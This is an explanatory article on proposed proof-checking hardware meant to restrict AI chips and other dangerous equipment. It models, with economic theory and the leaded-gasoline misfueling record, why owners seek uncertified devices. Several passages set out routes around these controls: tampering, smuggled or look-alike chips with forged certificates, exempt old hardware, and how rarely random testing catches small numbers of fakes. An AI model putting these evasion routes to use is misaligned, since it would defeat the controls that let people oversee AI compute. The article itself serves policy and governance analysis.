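# Owner demand for uncertified devices when certified hardware restricts use

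## Proof-checking hardware and the owner's alternatives to it

Proof-checking hardware is a proposed type of machine that acts only after verifying a formal proof, or a certificate representing one, that the action meets a safety specification. A formal proof is a chain of logical steps that a computer can check line by line. Some AI safety researchers want governments to require such hardware in computer chips, drones, DNA synthesizers and other equipment with which a powerful AI system, or a person using one, could cause a catastrophe.

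Proof-checking hardware would block a forbidden action, whereas a person can break an ordinary law and face punishment afterward. When a safety rule built into a device gets in the way, some owners will accept it, but others may look for a device without it. The protection everybody else gets depends on how many owners do so and what they then run.

### How the proposal works

In their short manifesto *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro worry that nobody will be able to vouch for an AI system far more capable than its makers. Even such a system cannot prove a false theorem, so they would let it propose any action, but have a simple, trusted device check a proof that the action is safe before it happens.

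People begin by writing a specification, which states what a program must or must not do in a language exact enough for a computer to reason about. It is easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but hard to specify "Don't harm humans". Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of this step, with AI helping them notice what they have left out.

An AI system then writes a program to do the job and a proof that the program meets the specification. Computer scientists call this combination proof-carrying code, a term from George Necula's work in the late 1990s. Producing it by hand takes enormous effort, so the proposal relies on AI. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested off-the-shelf language models on thousands of formal specifications. The models wrote verified code for 82% of them in the programming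 language Dafny, 44% in a verifiable form of Rust and 27% in Lean.

Next, a checker tests whether the proof is valid. Finding a proof can mean searching through an astronomical number of candidates, but checking one is quick. One existing checker for the proof language Metamath is 300 lines of Python, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof. In his 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognize. Nobody has to understand the program or its proof, because people need to trust only the specification, the checker and the machine that runs the checker.

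The proof checker sits inside a secure device that controls whether a program's actions are carried out. The device acts only if it receives a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro call this arrangement a provable contract. Sensors would detect attempts to open the device, which would then erase its cryptographic keys so that an intruder could not take it over.

The paper illustrates the benefit of proof-checking hardware with a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it from drones. A check could stop them at every stage. GPUs, the chips that run most AI, would not execute a program without a safety certificate, and DNA synthesizers and drones would not operate without a proof. Chip factories would not sell GPUs that lacked the check. The paper also outlines chips that work only inside a permitted area, and chips that need a steady supply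 of digital tokens, which a regulator could cut off to shut them down.

Makers would not do all this unprompted, so Tegmark and Omohundro call for a mandate modeled on drug regulation, in which a company must show that a product is safe before selling it. Society would agree on the standards, and the law would oblige "all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware" to make sure that it runs no code without a proof of compliance. They set no threshold for "sufficiently powerful". The most similar later proposal is a chip that works only when a verifier has approved each computing job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that such a chip is two to five years away.

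### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers devices that contain the checker. About a device that lacks one it establishes nothing.

Tegmark and Omohundro write that malicious users could not make an open-source AI model violate the specifications of "the hardware it must run on". The mathematics does not ensure that the model runs only on that hardware. Factory inspectors, customs officers and police would have to keep other suitable hardware unavailable, although the design was supposed to make their work unnecessary.

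Designers of related chip schemes address the owner's alternatives more directly. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), chips locked to permitted uses give technical assurance only after someone has located the chip factories, and perhaps the older computing clusters too. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a guarantee processor to AI chips and discuss at length the chips that would lack one. They worry about secret production and about stockpiles of legally bought chips. In response, they suggest a census of existing chips, random inspections and, for some fraction of the stock, recall and retrofitting.

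The 2023 paper does not estimate how many owners would want hardware outside the scheme. It accepts "a fair amount of inconvenience" and possibly great expense, and weighs these against a world economy of $105 trillion a year and the value of human survival. That comparison may well be right for humanity, but it is a poor guide to what an owner will do, because each owner bears all the inconvenience of the device and gets only a tiny share of the added safety.

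Tegmark and Omohundro's later work comes closer to the question of owner demand for uncertified devices but does not estimate that demand either. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which both co-wrote, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that a costly safety measure creates an incentive to disregard it, and call this burden a "safety tax". They are thinking more of AI developers than of chip owners. They also grant that technical solutions will not be enough unless the whole world adopts them. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in the post *Provably Safe AI*, hope for GPUs that run only constrained models. They foresee demand for these secure GPUs, rather than for unrestricted ones, after an AI-driven attack has brought down a power grid or a financial system.

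In his 2025 essay *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro concedes that people with free access to "untracked computers, GPUs, phones" can run and modify any model they want. He responds that harm generally comes from what a model does in the world, and that gatekeepers can demand valid records there. For example, websites could refuse uploads, and drone makers could block control by unidentified AI. This helps where the gatekeeper cooperates. But a drone maker that cooperates sells a certified drone, which moves the problem from the owner of the computer to the owner of the drone.

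In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that proofs can give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. In comments responding to this and related objections, Omohundro expected a "challenging period" in which older systems remain vulnerable, and called the human response to all of this "the great unknown".

### Five choices

An owner hampered by the rule can comply, tamper with the device, buy an uncertified one, keep or buy an older one, or go without.

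An owner who complies uses a certified device, one approved as containing the required control in working order, and gives up whatever it blocks. Many owners would hardly notice, because they use their GPUs for things like games and not for the forbidden training runs.

Tampering means removing or disabling the control on a device already owned, as some diesel owners do with emissions controls. Omohundro acknowledges in a 2025 essay that tampering is hard to prevent. A data center has guards and fences, but an adversary who physically holds a chip can probe and alter it.

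An uncertified device is one without the required control, whether it was made that way, altered later or built before the rule. A buyer might get a new one from a factory outside the scheme or from smugglers. Smuggled AI chips already circulate, and *The Closing Window* (2026) says they may not appear in the supply-chain and financial records that investigators rely on. US export controls on AI chips presuppose that officials can verify who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, the controls provide neither ability. To detect such devices, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes sting operations and monitoring of chip repair shops and informal resale.

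Keeping an old device takes the least effort. If the control arrives as an update to existing chips, owners "could simply choose to not update", according to the same proposal. Aarne and Petrie think a census could find most data-center chips, because a few large companies hold them. They expect consumer GPUs to be exempt, and they doubt that anyone could recall those already sold. An owner with modest computing needs might therefore be able to avoid certified hardware legally.

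Going without means dropping the task. It puts no unchecked machine into use, though the owner may lose something harmless and valuable.

The number of owners who leave the scheme matters, but so does the amount of computing power outside it. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers, but *The Closing Window* warns that even a small share of the world's chips could undermine a regime of restraint if they were untracked and sufficient for one large unmonitored training run.

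### Willing buyers and look-alikes

Demand for uncertified devices, properly speaking, comes from buyers who deliberately seek a device without the check, such as a laboratory looking for a DNA synthesizer that lacks it. A hospital that is sold an uncertified synthesizer with a forged certificate is a different case, because it wanted the check, paid for it, and would complain and return the device if it found out. Better seals and public registers protect the hospital, but they mostly show the laboratory what its device has to imitate. A count of counterfeits doesn't separate the two cases.

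If nobody checks devices, a buyer who wants to escape the restriction can use an openly uncertified one, which is the cheapest option. Once inspectors visit owners or networks require devices to identify themselves, an openly uncertified device may be confiscated or unable to connect. Buyers who still want to escape the restriction then want a look-alike, an uncertified device that passes for a certified one with inspectors, networks or other buyers. Some buyers will drop out because the disguise costs too much, so inspection can reduce demand for uncertified devices as well as shift it toward look-alikes. An owner who works offline and never meets an inspector doesn't need a look-alike.

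US export controls offer a partial parallel. Aarne and Petrie report that widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds after officials redrew the definition of a controlled AI chip in October 2023. The smuggled chips were genuine and the smugglers hid their sale, but buyers still moved to a concealed route when the legal one closed.

How good the disguise must be depends partly on the number of fakes. If testers examine a random fraction *p* of devices closely enough to expose any fake, the chance that they catch at least one of *n* fakes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Aarne and Petrie apply this to compromised chips leaving a factory. At one test per thousand devices, testers have a 63% chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 bad chips. For ten chips, the same formula gives about 1%. Random testing is therefore a much greater threat to someone assembling a secret data center than to someone with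 a few machines. A forger would still have trouble with any check that relies on cryptographic keys, because a copied label would not help. The forger would need keys from a genuine device or help from inside the factory.

### Price and lost function

The price penalty is how much more a certified device costs its owner to buy and run than an uncertified one. If a drone with the checker costs $1,100 over its life and the same drone without it costs $1,000, the price penalty is $100.

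The functionality penalty is the value an owner loses because the certified device blocks some tasks or does others more slowly or less reliably. For example, if a vaccine laboratory's synthesizer rejects a harmless sequence that the laboratory would pay up to $5,000 to make, the functionality penalty is $5,000.

A restriction is binding if it stops an owner from doing something they want to do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a ban on training runs spread across more than 16 GPUs. Such a ban would bind a company that wants to train on a thousand GPUs, but not a hobbyist who has only one.

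Tegmark and Omohundro expect checking to slow programs only slightly, since an operating system would check each program once and store the result. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the expense of building specifications and verification tools would be spread over many later systems. Both arguments concern speed or expense, and the chip would still reject programs that fail the check even if both penalties were small.

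The loss of functionality could be large. Tegmark and Omohundro think that powerful approved programs will "generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of such networks look too messy to verify. If this is taken literally, a certified GPU would not run today's language models, which are neural networks, until somebody had translated their abilities into ordinary verified code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance if that translation succeeds. If it comes late or works badly, an owner who bought the chip to run AI would lose most of its use. A regulator could reduce this loss by signing some models on other grounds, since a provable contract can also check signatures, but the mathematical guarantee would then be weaker.

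Cautious specifications add to the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss rules that are sufficient but not necessary for safety, which can forbid some harmless actions along with the harmful ones. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, who had declined to co-author the 2024 paper, challenged readers to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without also blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, who works on securing DNA synthesis. A subsidy could offset a price penalty for every owner at once, but if a rule blocked Esvelt's research, someone would have to relax it or write a better one.

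No government has mandated proof-checking hardware, so nobody has observed how its owners behave. The evidence comes from economic theory, engineering measurements of proof-checking overhead, market reports on buyers of restricted AI chips, and records and field studies of earlier restrictions on cars, trucks, phones and tractors.

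## Economic theory: when an owner prefers an uncertified device

Economists usually assume that people choose whichever option leaves them best off, once they have counted money, usefulness and risk. For an owner choosing between a certified device and an uncertified one, that assumption gives a short decision rule. Owner *i* prefers the uncertified device when

(*Pc* − *Pu*) + *Li* − *qS* − *Ri* > 0

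*Pc* and *Pu* are the costs of the certified and uncertified devices, and the difference between them is the price penalty. *Li* is this owner's functionality penalty. *q* is the chance that the authorities catch the owner, and *S* is the owner's resulting loss, such as a fine, a confiscated machine or a lost license. The expected sanction is *q* times *S*. *Ri* covers the other drawbacks of an uncertified device, such as a missing warranty or doubtful quality.

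Demand is the number of owners for whom the left side is above zero. *L* and *R* have the subscript *i* because they vary by owner. The other terms would also vary in real life (a hospital has more to lose from a raid than a hobbyist does), but holding them constant simplifies the arithmetic.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new rule covers a machine with 100,000 owners. Eighty percent of them lose nothing from the restriction because they never wanted to do what the certified device blocks. Another 15% lose $2,500 each, and the last 5% lose $10,000 each. The certified device costs $1,000 more. An owner of an uncertified device has a 1% chance of getting caught and losing $50,000, so the expected sanction is $500. The uncertified device's other drawbacks come to $1,500.

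The uncertified device saves every owner $1,000 but costs them $2,000 in risk and nuisance. Owners who lose nothing from the restriction would be $1,000 worse off with the uncertified device, so they comply. Owners who lose $2,500 from the restriction gain $1,500 by switching, and those who lose $10,000 gain $9,000. Therefore, 20,000 owners, or 20%, prefer the uncertified device.

If the price gap rises to $2,500, even owners with no use for the blocked functions gain $500 by leaving the scheme, and demand reaches 100%. If the gap stays at $1,000 but the chance of getting caught rises to 5%, the expected sanction becomes $2,500. Only the owners who lose $10,000 still want the uncertified device, and demand falls to 5%.

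| Net gain from an uncertified device | Price gap $1,000, *q* = 1% | Price gap $2,500, *q* = 1% | Price gap $1,000, *q* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 owners who lose nothing | −$1,000 | +$500 | −$3,000 |
| 15,000 owners who lose $2,500 | +$1,500 | +$3,000 | −$500 |
| 5,000 owners who lose $10,000 | +$9,000 | +$10,500 | +$7,000 |
| Demand | 20% | 100% | 5% |

A price penalty on certified devices gives every owner a reason to prefer an uncertified one, while a functionality penalty gives a strong reason to only the owners it restricts. When the price gap is $2,500, raising *q* from 1% to 2% is enough to bring the 80,000 unrestricted owners back to certified devices. Deterring the 5,000 most restricted owners takes a *q* of 19%, even at the lower price gap.

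The remedies differ as well. In the first case, if the government pays the whole $1,000 price gap, demand stays at 20% because the owners who lose $2,500 are still $500 better off without the check. If the government instead rewrites the specification so that nobody loses more than $1,000, demand falls to zero without any subsidy.

Averages can hide this demand. The average functionality penalty in the example is $875. An analyst who applied that average to every owner would calculate a net gain of −$125 per owner and predict no demand, even though 20,000 owners would prefer an uncertified device.

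### What the threat of punishment does

The concept of the expected sanction comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that a person commits an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits, so the rule can apply to a respectable laboratory as well as a smuggler.

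Becker writes the expected utility of an offense as

*EU* = *pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*)

where *Y* is what the offender gains, *f* is the punishment expressed in money, *p* is the probability of conviction and *U* converts money into satisfaction. For someone who is indifferent to risk, the expression reduces to *Y* − *pf*. That is the decision rule again, with *Y* standing for the price gap plus the lost functions minus the other drawbacks, and *pf* for *qS*.

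His *p* is the share of all offenses that end in conviction, which can be much lower than the share that inspectors detect. If inspectors find 5% of uncertified devices and courts punish one in five of those owners, *q* is 1%.

For an owner who is indifferent to risk, a 1% chance of losing $50,000 is as bad as a 5% chance of losing $10,000. An owner who dislikes risk responds more to a bigger punishment, and one who enjoys risk responds more to a higher chance of conviction. Experienced judges in Becker's day thought that a higher chance of conviction deterred better than a bigger punishment. Becker pointed out that, if they were right, offenders must like risk, at least over the range of punishments in use. The early estimates he cites, for seven types of American felony, mostly fit that pattern. But those felonies were crimes like robbery and car theft, and a company buying computer chips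 may be much more cautious.

The difference affects the cost of enforcement. Inspectors and courts are expensive, whereas a fine moves money from one party to another at little cost to society. If offenders were indifferent to risk, Becker's reasoning would favor very few convictions and very large fines. But a fine can't take more than the owner has, so a hobbyist with $20,000 faces an expected fine of at most $200 when *q* is 1%.

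Light enforcement can also have no effect. In the first case of the worked example, demand would still be 20% without any inspections. The missing warranty and doubtful quality already outweigh the $1,000 saving for the unrestricted owners, and a 1% chance of punishment is too small to deter anyone else.

### Buying a fake on purpose

Inspection gives owners a reason to pay to disguise an uncertified device. The closest theory concerns counterfeit luxury goods, whose buyers often know they are fake. Grossman and Shapiro (1988), in *Foreign counterfeiting of status goods*, start from the fact that a brand-name product combines quality with status. A counterfeit lets the buyer have the status without paying for the quality.

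A look-alike device offers the certificate without the check, much as a fake handbag offers the brand without the quality. But a fake handbag's buyer would prefer better stitching at the same price, whereas a look-alike's buyer wants the check gone, so a look-alike could sell for more than the genuine certified device.

In the decision rule, disguise raises *Pu* and lowers *q*. An owner will pay for it when it reduces the expected sanction by more than it costs. In the third case of the worked example, a 5% chance of getting caught cut demand to 5%. If a forger offers a $1,000 disguise that brings the chance back down to 1%, the disguise uses up the whole price saving but removes $2,000 of expected sanction. Owners who lose $2,500 from the restriction are then $500 better off with a disguised device than with a certified one, and demand returns to 20%. Everyone in that 20% wants the disguise,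 including the most restricted owners, who would otherwise have bought an undisguised device.

Grossman and Shapiro also observe that fakes harm the owners of genuine goods by lowering the label's status. Forged safety certificates could similarly harm honest owners, because inspectors who kept finding forgeries would have reason to examine those owners' devices more closely. That would make certified devices more burdensome to own.

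Tougher enforcement, one of the two policies they analyze, makes confiscation more likely. Its effect on demand for uncertified devices would depend on who loses the goods. When officials seize a device from its owner, the loss is part of *S*. When they seize it from a smuggler, the smuggler has to recover the loss from other customers, so *Pu* rises. A smuggler who bears the full cost of losing one shipment in five must charge 25% more on the rest to break even. Seizures from smugglers can therefore reduce demand even among buyers who don't fear punishment.

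### Old devices become more valuable

An owner may not need a smuggler or a forger if the rule exempts devices already in use. Such exemptions are common, and *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2005) gives several reasons for them. Building a control into new equipment is often cheaper than adding it to old equipment, and changing the rules for things people already own seems unfair. Existing owners can also organize against a rule, which future buyers cannot do. In the 1960s, Californian car owners successfully fought a requirement to retrofit their cars.

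In 1982, the economist Howard Gruenspecht worked out the drawback of rules that make new cars more expensive. Some buyers turn to used cars instead, which raises used-car prices. More old cars are then worth repairing, so owners scrap fewer of them. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues (2023), in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, illustrate this with a driver deciding whether to repair an old car after a crash. The driver repairs it if its value afterward would exceed the repair bill. Suppose the repair costs $700. The driver scraps the car if it would be worth $600 afterward, but repairs it if stricter rules for new cars raise that value to $800.

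Jacobsen and colleagues also gave what they believe is the first formal proof of this "Gruenspecht effect". In their basic model, everyone has either a new or a used vehicle, and anything that raises the price of new vehicles lowers the scrap rate. If people can also go without a vehicle, higher prices for new vehicles still increase old vehicles' share of the fleet, but the total number of old vehicles may rise or fall because fewer people own a vehicle.

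Gruenspecht estimated that the 1981 US emissions standards cut new-car sales by 2% to 5% over five years. According to Stavins, Gruenspecht calculated that carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell from the start. Six years after the standards took effect, emissions of all three pollutants were below the levels he projected without them.

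In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015) measured how a used vehicle's value affects whether its owner scraps it. Prices and scrapping affect each other, and both respond to other things, such as mechanics' wages. They therefore used changes in the price of gasoline, because a higher price makes fuel-efficient used cars more valuable relative to inefficient ones. In US registration and price data from 1999 to 2009, a 1% rise in a vehicle's value reduced its scrap rate by about 0.7%. Americans scrapped roughly 10.3% of 15-year-old vehicles in a year, so by that estimate a 10% rise in value would lower the rate to about 9.6%.

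Jacobsen and van Benthem then used this figure to simulate tighter US fuel-economy standards. In the simulation, 13% to 16% of the expected fuel savings were lost because people kept old vehicles longer. The result depends heavily on how readily buyers substitute old vehicles for new ones. When they halved that willingness, the share lost fell to 6.6%. It rose to 21.4% when they set the price of gasoline at $3 a gallon instead of $1.83. The response of scrapping to price comes from observed behavior, but the loss of fuel savings is simulated.

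Fuel-economy standards affect demand for used vehicles through lost function as well as price. Makers can meet a standard partly by selling fewer vehicles with large engines, so people who want one turn to the used market. In the simulation, prices rose more for large used cars, the kind the standard discouraged makers from selling new, than for small ones ($164 a year compared with $96).

For an owner with an exempt device, the expected sanction in the decision rule is zero. *Pu* is the cost of keeping the device running plus its resale value, and *R* includes its age and slowness. Stavins expects exemptions to do the most harm where equipment wears out and becomes obsolete slowly, as power plants and buildings do. AI chips become obsolete much faster, which should limit the effect for owners who want speed. But a faster certified chip is no use to an owner whose program it blocks, just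 as a newer tractor may not attract a farmer who wants to repair it without the dealer's software.

Rules for new goods can still work. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues found that air pollution per mile from new US vehicles has fallen by more than 99% since regulation began in the 1960s, and attributed between half and all of the decline to exhaust standards. Leakage weakened and delayed the benefit. A government can also act on old goods directly. Gruenspecht calculated that a $250 bounty for scrapping 15-year-old cars would give better environmental results than either the standards as adopted or no standards. In the decision rule, a bounty raises *Pu* because an owner who keeps the old device gives up the payment.

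### When the legal version is worse

The theory of copy restrictions concerns *L*. Digital rights management (DRM) is software that limits what a buyer can do with a music file or an electronic book, for example by preventing copies. It is meant to reduce piracy, but it restricts paying customers, and pirated files usually come without it.

Vernik, Purohit and Desai (2011), in *Music Downloads and the Flip Side of Digital Rights Management*, modeled consumers choosing between a traditional retailer, a legal download and a pirated copy. These choices determine the amount of piracy with and without DRM. In the model, piracy of downloads can fall when the seller removes DRM, because the legal file becomes more useful and stronger competition between downloads and CDs lowers the price of both.

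They find that piracy might fall, but it doesn't have to, and lower piracy doesn't guarantee the seller a higher profit. The competition between downloads and CDs has no obvious counterpart in a market where every new device must carry the same check, but the loss of usefulness applies here too. A regulator who adds restrictions to improve safety raises *L* for everyone who wanted the blocked functions, and some of those people may leave the scheme.

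Sales records give the theory some support. Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, compared albums from the four major record labels when some had dropped DRM and others had kept it. Removing DRM increased digital sales by 10% overall and by 30% for lower-selling albums, with no gain for top sellers. This is evidence that unrestricted files attracted buyers, but sales figures can't show how many of them would otherwise have pirated the music. Some may instead have discovered an obscure album because a friend could share it.

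*Don't think twice, it's all right* examines pirates through two large empirical studies and a further check with more than 2,000 college students. Its model indicates that dropping DRM could turn some pirates into paying customers. The model also includes "hardcore" pirates, whom a better legal product would not win over. In terms of the decision rule, some people pirate mainly because of *L*, while others would take the free copy even if *L* were zero.

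Safety rules can also make a legal product worse, though not always permanently. *Nonpecuniary costs of automobile emissions standards* (1985) estimates how much drivers lost in car quality, apart from what they paid. Under the first standards of the 1970s, this loss was greater than the cost of the pollution equipment and the extra fuel. Later technology let carmakers meet the standards while improving their cars, and the added cost of newer rules was much lower than people had believed. If proof-checking hardware followed the same course, demand for uncertified devices would be strongest in the early years, when the most unchecked machines would still be in use.

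### Motives and markets outside the rule

The decision rule omits resentment. Some owners may want to remove the check because they object to a device that can override them, even if it never blocks anything they do. The decision rule could include the amount they would pay to remove it, but that amount might depend on how the government introduced the requirement and whether owners thought it fair.

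Norms mostly reduce demand for uncertified devices. Becker allowed for them with a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to break the law, and he noted that education might increase respect for the law. Even modest scruples could greatly reduce demand among owners who are tempted only by price. In the second case of the worked example, 80,000 owners leave the scheme for a gain of $500 each. If each of them would give up $500 to stay within the law, demand falls from 100% to 20%. The same scruple would hardly affect an owner who stands to gain $10,500. Norms can also weaken as people see others break the law without being punished, so one owner's choice can weaken the next owner's scruples.

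The rule also assumes that owners already know what they want, but sellers can persuade them that the check is a nuisance or that nobody ever gets caught. Sellers can also reduce *R*. In the first case, a dealer who offered a private warranty and reliable repairs might reduce the other drawbacks from $1,500 to $400. Owners with no use for the blocked functions would then gain $100 from an uncertified device, and demand would rise from 20% to 100% with no change in the law or in the price of either device.

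Finally, the model treats prices as fixed, although *Pu* may depend on how many people buy. The supply of old devices cannot grow, so extra demand raises their price and deters some buyers. A factory making new uncertified devices may be able to charge less as it expands. Suppose that 20,000 restricted owners switch because of lost function, and their business lets such a factory cut its price by $1,100. The price gap in the first case becomes $2,100, and the other 80,000 owners now gain $100 each by switching. Secret production might never reach that scale, since a larger factory is easier to find. But if it could, reducing the functionality penalty early would prevent more switching than the number of restricted owners suggests.

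### Which quantities can be measured

The price gap is the easiest term to observe. Price records show it directly for leaded and unleaded gasoline, and market reports give some indication of it for restricted and unrestricted AI chips. Laws and court files show the official part of *S*, but not the customers or reputation an owner also loses.

*q* is harder to estimate because it requires the number of offenders as well as the number caught, and enforcement agencies rarely know how many offenders they missed. Inspections of randomly chosen vehicles or devices can supply the missing number if inspectors can recognize a violation.

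Researchers can sometimes infer *L* from prices. *Are Digital Rights Valuable?* (Oestreicher-Singer and Sundararajan, 2006) used the prices of electronic books whose publishers permitted different uses to estimate what those permissions were worth. The same approach could compare machines that are alike except for a restriction. It works best where many similar products differ in what they allow, and they would not differ in this way under a mandate that put the same check in every new device. *R* is the hardest term to estimate because warranty, quality and trust in the seller all affect it, and studies seldom separate them.

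A count of uncertified devices shows only that the sum was above zero for the people who bought them. To tell whether price or lost function motivated them, a researcher must know something about the other terms. The most informative cases are those in which one motive is nearly absent. If a control raises the price but blocks nothing the owner wants, its removal suggests that price was the motive. If buyers pay more for the version without the control, price cannot be their reason. Someone who pays $3,000 extra for an otherwise identical machine must value the absence of the restriction at no less than $3,000 plus enough to offset any risk of punishment.

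## Price records and roadside inspections: leaded gasoline in cars built for unleaded

The American switch to unleaded gasoline is the best historical measure of how drivers respond to a price penalty. From the mid-1970s, drivers of most new cars had to buy unleaded gasoline, which was slightly more expensive, to protect the car's pollution control device. The device hardly limited what they could do with the car, so they had little reason other than price to use leaded gasoline. Millions still bought the cheaper leaded fuel, a practice regulators called misfueling or fuel switching.

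Refiners had added lead to gasoline since the 1920s because it was a cheap way to raise octane, the fuel's resistance to igniting too early in the engine. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) describes how lead became a problem when carmakers began fitting catalytic converters in model year 1975 to meet exhaust limits. The converters remove carbon monoxide, unburned hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, but lead ruins them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore required gasoline retailers to offer unleaded fuel, and required carmakers to give converter cars a narrow filler neck that only the unleaded nozzle would fit.

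A car with a catalytic converter corresponds to a certified device, and putting leaded gasoline in it is a kind of tampering, although drivers often ruined the converter only as a side effect of saving money. In test programs, the EPA found that a single tankful of leaded fuel tripled a car's hydrocarbon emissions on average and doubled its carbon monoxide.

The filler neck did not reliably keep out leaded fuel. Some gas stations pumped leaded fuel through nozzles small enough to fit it. The Department of Energy's *Motor Gasoline Deregulation and The Gasoline Tilt* (1979) lists tamperproof necks among the possible remedies for misfueling, which suggests that drivers were already tampering with ordinary ones.

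### A few cents a gallon

The slide presentation *Phasing Lead Out of Gasoline, a Case Study* gives average US pump prices per liter from 1976 to 1990. The table converts them to cents per gallon, without adjusting for inflation.

| Year | Leaded regular (cents per gallon) | Extra for unleaded regular (cents per gallon) | Extra as a share of the leaded price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 59 | 2 | 3.4% |
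| 1977 | 62 | 4 | 6.5% |
| 1978 | 63 | 4 | 6.3% |
| 1979 | 86 | 4 | 4.7% |
| 1980 | 119 | 6 | 5.0% |
| 1981 | 131 | 7 | 5.3% |
| 1982 | 122 | 8 | 6.6% |
| 1983 | 116 | 8 | 6.9% |
| 1984 | 113 | 8 | 7.1% |
| 1985 | 112 | 8 | 7.1% |
| 1986 | 86 | 7 | 8.1% |
| 1987 | 90 | 5 | 5.6% |
| 1988 | 90 | 5 | 5.6% |
| 1989 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 115 | 1 | 0.9% |

The Department of Energy reported that unleaded gasoline cost an average of 4.4 cents more than leaded at full-service pumps, but it had seen gaps as high as 14 cents. The EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) put the gap at seven cents between the regular grades and up to 25 cents between leaded regular and unleaded premium.

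A driver who saved eight cents a gallon and used 500 gallons a year would save $40, or $1.20 on a 15-gallon fill. But according to the EPA Journal, misfueling added about 19 cents a gallon to owners' costs, more than the eight cents saved, because the engines ran worse and needed more maintenance. Leaded fuel fouled spark plugs, corroded exhaust systems and made oil changes more frequent.

In the decision rule, those costs belong to *R*, the other drawbacks of evading the control, and they exceed the price gap. A well-informed driver who cared only about money would have bought unleaded. But drivers saw the saving every time they filled up, while the repair bills came later, with nothing on them to link the repairs to the fuel. Forecasts of demand for uncertified devices should therefore start from the costs owners notice, which may differ greatly from those an engineer would calculate.

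*Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), the EPA's economic analysis of its lead rules, found that the retail price gap between leaded and unleaded gasoline was three to four times the difference in manufacturing cost. The agency suspected that some stations priced leaded low to attract customers, treating it as "the fighting grade". A certified chip might similarly cost only slightly more to make than an uncertified one but sell for much more.

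### What the inspectors found

The EPA's *Motor vehicle tampering survey* appeared from 1978 to 1993. Inspectors examined cars and light trucks in use and sorted them into four classes. *Motor Vehicle Tampering Survey-1979* (1980) covered 2,499 vehicles. Inspectors classed 18.0% as tampered, meaning somebody had removed or disabled at least one emissions control. Another 46.5% were "arguably tampered", 2.2% were malfunctioning and 33.3% were in order.

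The 1984 survey was larger, with 4,426 vehicles from model years 1975 to 1984 in 14 cities. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *Smog Control Abuse Cited*, inspectors found obvious tampering in 22% of them, arguable tampering in 29% and malfunctions in 4%. Fourteen percent of the vehicles required unleaded fuel but were running on leaded.

Inspectors called a vehicle "arguably tampered" when they could not tell whether someone had damaged a control on purpose. For example, the owner or a careless mechanic might have disconnected a hose, or it might have come loose with age. The true tampering rate was therefore between 18.0% and 64.5% in 1979, and between 22% and 51% in 1984. Since the lower figure rose and the upper one fell, the two surveys can't show whether tampering became more common.

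Misfueling is easier to interpret than disabling a control, which an owner may do for reasons unrelated to the price of fuel. Schwartz and colleagues report misfueling rates of 13.5% in the 1982 survey and 15.5% in the 1983 survey. They also write that almost 100 million vehicles required unleaded fuel, so the 1983 rate implies about 15 million misfueled vehicles.

Many drivers apparently used cheaper leaded gasoline without tampering with their cars' emission controls. In the EPA Journal's *Protecting Our Air* (1984), Joseph Cannon, the agency's head of air programs, said that almost 26% of vehicles in the latest survey had tampered controls, about 14% were misfueled, and over a third had one or both problems. By subtraction, no more than about 7% had both, so at least half of the misfueled vehicles showed no clear tampering.

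Schwartz and colleagues think the surveys understate misfueling, because owners could decline the inspection. The real figures for the owners who refused are unknown, but if one owner in ten refused and half of those were misfueling, a measured rate of 14% would mean a true rate of nearly 18%.

*Patterns of Vehicle Misfueling in 1981 and 1982* (1984) provides a partial check on this because it uses gasoline diaries from 5,000 families across the country, which didn't require anyone to let an inspector near the car. It also found that misfueling was widespread and varied by region and vehicle age. But the diaries relied on families to record their own misfueling, which is a weakness too.

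Misfueling by a minority of drivers could greatly increase emissions. Schwartz and colleagues report that lead poisoning of the converters in newer cars increased hydrocarbon emissions by 500%. If 14% of otherwise identical cars emitted six times as much as the rest, the fleet would emit 70% more hydrocarbons than with full compliance. But the converter rule still helped. Johnson (1988), in *Automotive Emissions*, notes that emissions from passenger cars kept falling despite high rates of tampering and fuel switching.

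### Old cars and inspected cars

Misfueling was more common in older vehicles. Schwartz and colleagues expected it to increase as the converter fleet aged, and the price records are consistent with this. Unleaded gasoline cost eight cents more than leaded in both 1982 and 1983, so a wider price gap can't explain the rise in misfueling from 13.5% to 15.5%, although some of the rise may be due to chance.

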